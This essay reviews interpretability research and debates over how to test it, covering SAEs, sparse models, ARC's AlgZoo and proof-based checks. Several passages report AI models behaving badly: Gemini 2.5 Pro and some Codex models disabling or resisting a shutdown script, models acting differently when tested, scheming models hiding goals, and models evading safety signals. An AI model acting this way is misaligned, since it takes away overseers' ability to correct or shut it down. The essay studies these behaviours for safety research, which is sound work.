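Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and doubt that better tests would rescue the mechanistic approach. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce the behaviour people care about. Meteorologists forecast rain without tracking molecules. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a modern model, which takes up terabytes, to a paragraph. They also argue that any summary short enough to understand would leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

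A safety team may need to explain only one decision rather than the whole model, which weakens the point about size. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a model that deceives people only in rare circumstances could otherwise behave exactly as a short explanation predicts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, which they describe as a series of techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one example, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They call the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped develop.

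Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that the returns look small only if people define interpretability narrowly. Careful study of how networks work has improved image classifiers and helped researchers design new kinds of language model. But Potts concedes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it through further training and a new system prompt, as far as the public knows without any circuit analysis.

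Hendrycks and Hiscott instead attribute the focus on mechanisms to taste. They think people with a mathematical bent are drawn to the idea of a complete, orderly account, and that Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers have kept this work well funded. If they are right, neither looser standards of proof nor a usefulness requirement would change what these researchers want to study, though either might change what they can get funded.

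### What has changed since 2023

By 2024, Casper was sorting interpretability work into five tiers, from mere assertion up to a net benefit for safety. Most of the good recent work was in the third tier, where a method does a useful kind of task but only in a toy or hand-picked setting. Casper thought researchers had barely reached the fourth tier, where a method has to compete with the alternatives. The best example was a study that extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

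Casper had also listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might do. The paper did only the three that Casper considered most likely, all demonstrations of some kind. The other seven included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour and beating a standard fine-tuning method. So a year after the original critique, a leading laboratory could still publish a celebrated result without passing the kind of test Casper wanted.

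The complaint about human labour has become outdated fastest, because AI agents can now run many of the experiments that experts once did by hand. Cammarata's account of neurons in trillion-parameter models suggests that size is also less of a barrier than it was. Models now misbehave in more interesting ways, and researchers have begun to use their tools on this misbehaviour. During a safety audit, for example, Anthropic subtracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less aware that it was being tested.

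This last change makes it harder to blame only the tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but saw only minor signs of it before 2025. Someone who wanted to do useful safety work on GPT-2 in 2022 would have found no scheming to investigate. Some of the toy work from that period may therefore reflect a lack of better subjects, regardless of what reviewers asked for.

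### DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes what the team does instead.

A project starts from a "North Star", a real goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when people test them. Nobody can work on future models yet, so the team picks a proxy task on a current one. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researcher believe they had come closer to the North Star. Exploratory projects can begin without a proxy, but the team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and then looks for an objective task to confirm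 it. The confirmation shouldn't rely on interpretability's own vocabulary. Showing that a feature "represents" something counts for less than showing that a change to the model's internals alters its behaviour as predicted.

The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Analysing the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they stopped there. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally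 resisted, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.)

The DeepMind team expects more justification for work on toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small. The team believes that researchers can too easily spend their time on quirks that won't appear in the most advanced models, so anyone who studies a small model needs an especially convincing North Star and proxy task. On the previous view, a strict standard of proof makes small models attractive because researchers can check so much of them. DeepMind's standard reverses that incentive, since a researcher who has checked all of a small model still has to explain why the work matters.

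The same caution applies to model organisms, because their traits are deliberately planted. This is awkward for the team, whose own examples of good proxy tasks include finding a model organism's hidden goal.

### Why better SAE scores taught the team so little

The DeepMind team draws its main evidence for its new approach from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. Anthropic's failed tanh experiment showed that an SAE can score well and still produce features that nobody can interpret. DeepMind's experience also raises the question of what the scores would mean even if the features looked interpretable.

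Researchers mostly scored SAEs as Anthropic had, on how accurately they reproduce a model's activations (reconstruction) and how few features they use (sparsity). An SAE that uses more features can copy more detail, so the two goals conflict. Researchers therefore called a new design better if its reconstruction was more accurate at the same sparsity.

The team found designs that improved this trade-off. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew how to interpret a small improvement. If the error fell by a tenth, the team couldn't tell from the score whether the SAE could now reveal a hidden goal that it would have missed before. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda describes the metrics as "pretty mediocre" and doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024.

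Scoring the features for readability can also mislead, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out in the team's 2025 report on its negative results. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature, test how well the description predicts the feature's activity, and average the scores. An SAE could have 100,000 features, of which 96,000 each detect one particular pair of words and the other 4,000 represent everything important in some unreadable way, and its average score would still be excellent. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

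Their main experiment tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in a user's request, a task unrelated to interpretability. Many of the harmful requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but only asked the model to do something like count the words. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, and kept 1,014 similar examples for validation. A further 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that the probes had never seen.

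The team expected the SAE to do best on this unfamiliar set. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activations at one layer, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The opposite happened. The linear probe had an AUROC (the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes that used around 20 features fit it and handled similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

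Another result helps explain why reconstruction scores had been so uninformative. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations with one trained on the originals. The probe trained on reconstructions scored just 0.0018 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set, a gap about 27 times as large. The reconstructions had lost some of the information needed for the unfamiliar set, which an average reconstruction score would not show.

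SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the two original datasets. One feature responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers cleaned the data, which probably made the linear probe look better. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could uncover such patterns about as well. Their probing experiments, on a wide range of datasets, also found no consistent advantage for SAEs, and a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks. Two of the study's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind report, so the two sets of results aren't entirely independent.

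DeepMind scaled back its SAE research because of this and other disappointing findings. It still considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, simpler tools usually work better.

Anthropic researcher Sam Marks thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. Even a perfect SAE, which broke a model's activity into exactly the concepts the model uses, might not produce a better probe. The result could mean that limiting probes to a few understandable concepts doesn't help them generalise better, which would be a fact about interpretability in general and not about SAEs. Marks was pleased that researchers had begun to test their tools on practical tasks, but thought they had often picked tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping. Nanda replied that the decision rested on several failures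 together, and that the field shouldn't have to search so hard for a use for a tool it had invested in so heavily.

Both points seem right to me about what such a test can show. This one showed that SAEs were the wrong tool for this job, but not whether the problem lay in the SAEs, the concept of harmful intent or the original reasoning.

Nobody had imposed a strict standard of proof in this case. Reconstruction and sparsity scores don't establish that an explanation is true, and researchers applied them to large models as well as small ones. Yet these convenient scores guided much of the field's work for a year or more, which supports the view that the choice of test can steer research even when the test isn't demanding.

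### A checklist, and a way to measure

In 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues tried to turn the demand for usefulness into a general standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they call work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They grade work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it demonstrates that the action helps. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found, one of the most carefully verified results of its time, falls in the lowest category on both, although Orgad and colleagues value it as groundwork.

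Their checklist asks researchers to:

1. Define the problem they eventually want to solve.
2. Identify who would use the result.
3. Propose a specific action.
4. Carry out that action and measure its effects.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
6. Judge success by practical criteria, such as whether the method beats prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

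Orgad and colleagues also make the most direct claim about publication, arguing that reviewers accept papers for new methods without asking for an application and may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. The figure they give supports this only modestly. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable. This shows that many researchers struggled to meet the standard even when they knew about it, but it doesn't measure how reviewers at ordinary conferences treat applied work.

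Hullman objects in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that "a concrete task" is still too vague. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, already defines one. A researcher must specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the decision-maker sees (the signal), and a rule that scores each action in each state. The researcher also needs to know how often each state occurs and how it relates to the signal.

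In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether a model was trained on toxic comments. The model either was or wasn't, and the auditor either flags it or doesn't. The signal is the model's text, along with an explanation based on SAE features, and the score is the share of correct decisions. The researcher can then calculate how much the signal could help an ideal decision-maker:

value of information = best expected score with the signal − best expected score without it

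Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the models are toxic, so an auditor with no signal is right 50% of the time, and that real auditors with SAE explanations are right 54% of the time. The meaning of this four-point improvement depends on how well an ideal decision-maker could do. If the ideal is 55%, the auditors have gained four-fifths of the available benefit, and the task was too weak to reveal much about the tool. If the ideal is 90%, they have gained a tenth of it, and either the explanations are poor or people don't know how to use them.

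Hullman adds that a typical explanation can't improve on an ideal decision-maker's performance, because it only repackages information that such a decision-maker could already extract. It can only help real people get closer to that performance. This depends on what the signal includes. If a model hides something from its users, its activations may contain information that its text doesn't, and the researcher would have to count the activations as part of the signal.

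The framework makes it much easier to tell a bad tool from a bad test, which was the difficulty in the dispute between Nanda and Marks. Hullman acknowledges that it doesn't determine which task to use. It also requires researchers to know the true state in each case. That is easy enough for toxic training data, since they can train one model with the toxic comments and another without them. But they don't know the true state when deception may have arisen by accident, because that is what they are trying to find out.

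### Whether the bias disappears or moves

Any proxy can fail to track the goal it stands for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team's answer is to keep looking for flaws in its own proxies and replace any that no longer track the goal. That is sensible advice, but deciding whether a proxy still tracks the goal takes the researcher's judgement, which the objective task was supposed to help with.

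Usefulness tests also need answers to score against, and the easiest way to get them is to plant them. *AuditBench* (2026), which scores tools on how well they help an AI agent uncover hidden behaviours, found that success depended heavily on how developers had trained in the behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. A field that rewarded high scores on such tests could become very good at finding planted behaviours without becoming as good at finding natural ones.

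Other critics worry that usefulness tests will lead researchers to neglect understanding. The forum post that described pragmatic interpretability as a trap predicts that researchers will come to judge their work by what they can change in a model rather than what they learn about it, because changes are easier to assess. DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by having a researcher predict the effect of changing a prompt. But its own shutdown investigation succeeded without anyone looking inside the model. If researchers choose the simplest adequate method, and that method is often to read what the model wrote, a usefulness test may steer them away from interpretability altogether. The team accepts this because it cares more about safety than about keeping the field's name.

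Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic produced some of the work that DeepMind most admires, though it didn't work in quite the way DeepMind recommends. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. One project began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" persona is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the persona. They needed that direction before they could ask whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak, and they might never have found it if they had started with a proxy task.

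DeepMind suggests that Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which offer plenty to discover. A doctoral student with an older public model has neither advantage. That may be true, but it suggests that the timing of a test matters as well as its content. Researchers who must show usefulness within two weeks are more likely to choose questions whose answers can already be scored than those who can start with a vague question and show usefulness at the end of the project.

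The clearest sign that the bias has moved is DeepMind's advice about problems that lack a good proxy. Future models may reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and the team considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models. But it thinks researchers should usually wait, because nobody on the team knows what these models will look like. It also says it would be reasonable to leave lie detection alone until someone finds better natural examples of models lying. Both may be good decisions about how to use limited time, but they put off work on deception because nobody can yet score it, and they come from the people who have argued hardest against studying toy models.

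## The view that small, fully checked systems should come first

In December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for more work on tiny models, the same month that Google DeepMind's team asked for extra justification for such work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao urges researchers to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks, to start with models small enough to make that realistic, and to test their results more strictly than they do now. Someone who agrees with Gao can accept that strict standards push researchers towards small models, because they think research should start there.

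### Why full understanding might be worth the wait

Gao compares two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and learn a little from each attempt, or use a debugger to look directly at what the program is doing. People who switch to the debugger often discover that several of their assumptions were false. Testing a model's behaviour is like printing values, and it works worst when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and a scheming one, which hides its real goals until it can act on them, might answer every test question identically.

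The other reason is that developers who don't know why a safety technique works can't tell whether it will keep working in their next model. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until the problem goes away similarly can't tell when it will come back. Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from the models of 2025.

Gao also thinks this kind of research gives researchers good feedback. They can replace a feature's real activations with the ones its written explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. Causal scrubbing tests explanations of circuits in a similar way. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the stronger ones.

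This creates an incentive problem. A team that adopts a harder test may do much more work to find a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one, and Gao says nobody wants to write that paper. Gao proposes that the field value rigour much more.

This counts against the view that strict standards already dominate the field. If reviewers insisted on the hardest tests, passing one would be an advantage, but Gao describes a field where it helps very little. This is one researcher's impression, without figures on what reviewers accept. But Gao would like strict standards to have more influence, and the account fits the earlier evidence that most studies used ad hoc evaluations.

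### Training a model to be readable

Gao's optimism rests largely on a project at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new language models to be easy to read, instead of searching a finished model for a circuit.

A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part affects the others. In an ordinary, "dense" model, almost none of them are zero, so every neuron has many connections. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 remained nonzero. A model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

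They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could reach a loss of 0.15 with all the other parts frozen at their average activation. A model would get that loss if it always gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the team instead froze only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

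The circuit for closing quotations has just 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

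Each of the 26 attention heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 64 channels. Gao says the new method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but admits that comparing a specially built model with an existing one isn't quite fair. The ablation test was also a little stricter than in 2022, because OpenAI's team averaged activations over all the training text, not just over similar sentences. The parts frozen at those averages therefore gave the circuit no information about the form of the task.

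The best result was a correct prediction of how a model would fail. The model detects whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The team reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Researchers therefore learned something new about ordinary models by studying a readable one, although all the models were small and the team had picked circuits that looked simple.

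Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When the team changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest building a sparse model to stand in for a dense one in a single narrow area, such as deception. When Gao announced the work in a 2025 forum post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two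 attention channels.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail causal scrubbing. In early tests, even its rule for irrelevant parts, which replaces their activations with activations from other inputs, was much harder to satisfy than replacing them with an average.

The gap turned out to be important. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the algorithm a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods" had to continue with "is" and "when rita went to the woods" with "when". The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Nobody had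 trained the model on the nonsense task, so the search had built the circuit from parts the model uses for other things.

Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the data used to find circuits, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it mostly matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 runs that reached the target. Many of those runs had found only the wrong rule, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

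Drori froze the discarded parts at zero, while OpenAI's team used averages, so these failures may not all apply to the original circuits. Drori had switched to zero early on because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The wish for a small, readable circuit had influenced the test, even in a project meant to check someone else's rigour.

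Drori blames the algorithm for extracting circuits, not the idea of training sparse models. A commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the parts left out of a circuit to remove, so that the circuit passes only if it still works after the most damaging combination of removals.

### What it takes to explain 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, set a much harder test in January 2026. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it failed to understand another with 432 despite substantial effort.

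ARC defines explaining a model as estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, not by running it on examples. ARC judges an estimate partly by whether it is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It also uses "surprise accounting", which counts the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. A check that could have gone either way adds one bit of surprise, as does each bit of the model's accuracy that the explanation doesn't predict. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model during training.

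The simplest worked example has ten parameters. It receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which in this case is just the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC proved that the difference between the model's two output scores is always

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two they have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. From that small mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the measured one. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters cost 14 bits of surprise, comparing a₀ and a₁ in the first four regions cost 4, and the two near-matches cost 22. ARC considers the total of 40 bits plausible for the amount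 of optimisation involved.

The 432-parameter model does the same task with ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others leave out a different item instead. ARC then used this idea to build by hand a model with 22 hidden neurons that was right 99% of the time.

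Many circuit papers would probably present that as a success, but ARC calls its explanation incomplete. 11 of the neurons remain largely unexplained, most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade model, and nobody has dealt with the errors from all the approximations. ARC also can't yet estimate the model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would regard doing so as a major breakthrough.

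ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. Like Gao's complaint, this suggests that very strict standards haven't influenced the field enough to explain its focus. ARC calls its own approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability", because an algorithm could produce a good estimate that no person can follow.

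### Using proofs to measure understanding

Gross and colleagues had already tried in 2024 to make understanding measurable. Their models pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by checking them all, which requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to rely on knowing how the model works. Each model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees and applied them to 151 trained models.

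| Proof | Understanding it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | None | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Intermediate | How the model divides into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Best of the shortest group | The full account of attending and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the researcher can't explain. It has to count small errors as if they all pushed the model towards the wrong answer, even when they cancel out in practice. Several of the shorter proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

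Even so, trying to write a proof can expose a weak explanation. Researchers had published two accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a family of problems from abstract algebra. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) showed that both had missed much of the internal structure. Its fuller account led to meaningful guarantees for a large share of the networks, and many of the rest were found to work differently. This is good evidence for the small-first view because experts thought they had already explained these toy models.

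Writing proofs by hand for each model and task doesn't scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross also worked, tries to generate them from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes many layers with one set of features. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time:

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start could be 1,024 times larger by the end. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron together, so the team trained crosscoders to avoid this. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The method produces meaningful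 guarantees for single MLP layers but not yet for a whole model.

### A one-layer model with too many connections

Anthropic's August 2026 study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that real text makes the problem hard even in a one-layer model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wanted to read the model's connections as fixed rules, such as "this token makes that one more likely". The model had 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

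Many of these connections are useless or harmful, and a researcher who relied on the largest ones could be misled. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest direct connection from the fragment "IN" favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The team thinks this happens because the model squeezes thousands of possible connections through a channel only 256 numbers wide, so some unwanted ones come along with the useful ones.

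Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output barely harmed the model. But nearly half the connections in a random sample of the full set improved its predictions at least slightly. That leaves tens of millions of connections to interpret, even though the model has only one layer. Turner and colleagues doubt that ranking connections better would help much, and think researchers need to divide up the model differently. Choosing a small model doesn't guarantee an easy project, because it can still be far too complicated to read.

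### Whether the findings transfer

Studying small systems first is worthwhile only if the results hold in larger models. Neuroscientists have taken a similar risk by studying simple animals. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by studying the squid's giant nerve fibre, and the same basic mechanism operates in human neurons. But although researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons in 1986, they still can't predict all the worm's behaviour from it.

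Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, draws on neuroscience to ask what it means for two models to have the "same" mechanism. Different nerve networks can produce the same result in different ways, but neuroscientists still generalise about types of cell by comparing what the cells do, when they are active and how they connect. Trott proposes five ways to compare components across AI models: what function they perform, where they are in the model, when they appear during training, how they interact with other components, and what patterns in the weights they correspond to.

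Trott tested two of these, position and timing, on attention heads that look back at the previous token. The experiment covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that differed only in their random starting point. The timing was consistent. The heads usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed them earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing.

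So researchers may be able to learn from a small model what to look for in a larger one, and roughly when it will develop, but not where it will be. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because looking back one token is about as simple and useful as a mechanism can be, the models all learned from the same data, and Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. A mechanism for deception might depend much more on how developers trained a particular model.

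Readability may transfer less well than mechanisms do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can understand many individual weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. Researchers also can't fix this simply by removing connections from a finished model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on an image model, and the model's circuits became slightly larger.

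### A general lesson from one example

A field can also transfer a finding that was wrong to begin with. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this happened with the image model InceptionV1. Some of its neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, researchers must untangle a network before they can study it, which is why they put so much work into SAEs.

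Cammarata and Chris Olah found the original example in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the dog neurons were storing the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no other published circuit that fits this description. The model's final layer was unreadable for a more ordinary reason, its architecture. Standard improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata also thinks most neurons that still seem to respond to unrelated things came to do so in small steps. One responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

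Language models changed too. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata puts little weight on these percentages and once removed them from the essay, but early reviewers felt lost without a number.

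If Cammarata is right, the larger and newer models are easier to read than the ones researchers used as test cases, which undermines the assumption that small or old models show a difficulty in its simplest form. By Cammarata's account, two researchers saw one striking example, and the field drew a general conclusion from it without establishing that any later neuron used the supposed hidden information. Too much checking didn't cause that mistake, and a stricter test might have prevented it. A toy model couldn't have settled the matter, because showing that superposition can happen in an artificial network doesn't show that it explains InceptionV1.

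There has been little direct response so far. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which texts Goodfire, Cammarata's company, had used. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so testingthewaters suggested testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that holds for ordinary text may fail on these inputs.

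*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, provides independent support, though it doesn't address the essay. They found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, so researchers may not need the extra network. The difficulty that Turner and colleagues found remains, because the connections between units can be full of interference even when each unit has a clear meaning.

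### Whether anyone can reach the goal

The main objection under Gao's post is that nobody can fully understand a large model. One commenter points out that a model absorbs more of the world's detail than a person could hold in mind. Gao might reply that the person only has to answer one question at a time. But to be certain of any answer, they would have to rule out a hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it, which again requires understanding the whole model. They could instead accept an answer that is well supported but not certain. The commenter used to find this more promising, but now thinks that components like the backup and negative heads that Wang and colleagues found make it hard in practice. And if ambitious researchers accept this weaker standard, it isn't clear how they differ from pragmatic ones.

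Another commenter replies that ambitious work could ultimately achieve more. Most practical safety methods find a warning signal inside or outside the model and try to reduce it, which creates pressure for the model to hide the signal instead of losing the behaviour behind it. Someone who understands the cause can correct it directly, and their understanding may be harder to evade. The commenter thinks a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its current results look very limited.

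The objection is strong against complete understanding by a single person, but it doesn't show that better understanding stops being useful short of that. The reply depends on having enough time. By early 2026, researchers had met ARC's most demanding standard for a model with 32 parameters but not for one with 432, and the models people most need to understand have billions or trillions. AI could shorten the work considerably, especially where a computer can check each step, as with a proof or an estimate of accuracy. The objector likes most of the ambitious programmes and wants some researchers to continue with them, so the practical disagreement is mainly about how many researchers should do so.

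## What interpretability papers study, and whether standards explain it

Strict standards could have steered the field only if someone applied them before researchers settled on small models and well-defined tasks. The publication record gives little evidence that anyone applied such standards, or that the standards came first.

### Nine years of calls for rigour

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people called models interpretable without any agreed way to check. They described three kinds of test. In the most demanding, real users do a real job with the help of an explanation, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, and the least demanding uses a formula instead of people. A researcher who took this ranking seriously would have moved from toy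 problems to real ones.

Three years later, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition and striking images, and they asked for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The demanding tests for circuits, causal scrubbing and the three criteria of Wang and colleagues, came in 2022, and Casper asked for engineering benchmarks in 2023. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still citing recent papers that call for falsifiable and reproducible claims. If researchers had generally taken Leavitt and Morcos's advice, others would have little reason to repeat it six years later.

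The most direct evidence on enforcement comes from *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), in which Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write that the field has developed without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. Their main example is the pair of papers on group operations whose accounts later turned out to be incomplete. Both passed peer review even though they contradicted each other about the same mechanism and used methods too different to compare. Both studied tiny networks doing exact mathematics, where strict checking should have been easiest.

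Lan and colleagues want a new reviewing system, so they have a reason to stress the faults of the current one, and they didn't count what reviewers had asked for. But other researchers describe a similar lack of agreement. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who study circuits used "faithfulness" to mean two different things. Some meant that the circuit does the task well, which is a reason to leave out components that hurt performance. Others meant that the circuit behaves like the full model, which is a reason to include those components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. Some papers chose components by one definition and scored them by the other.

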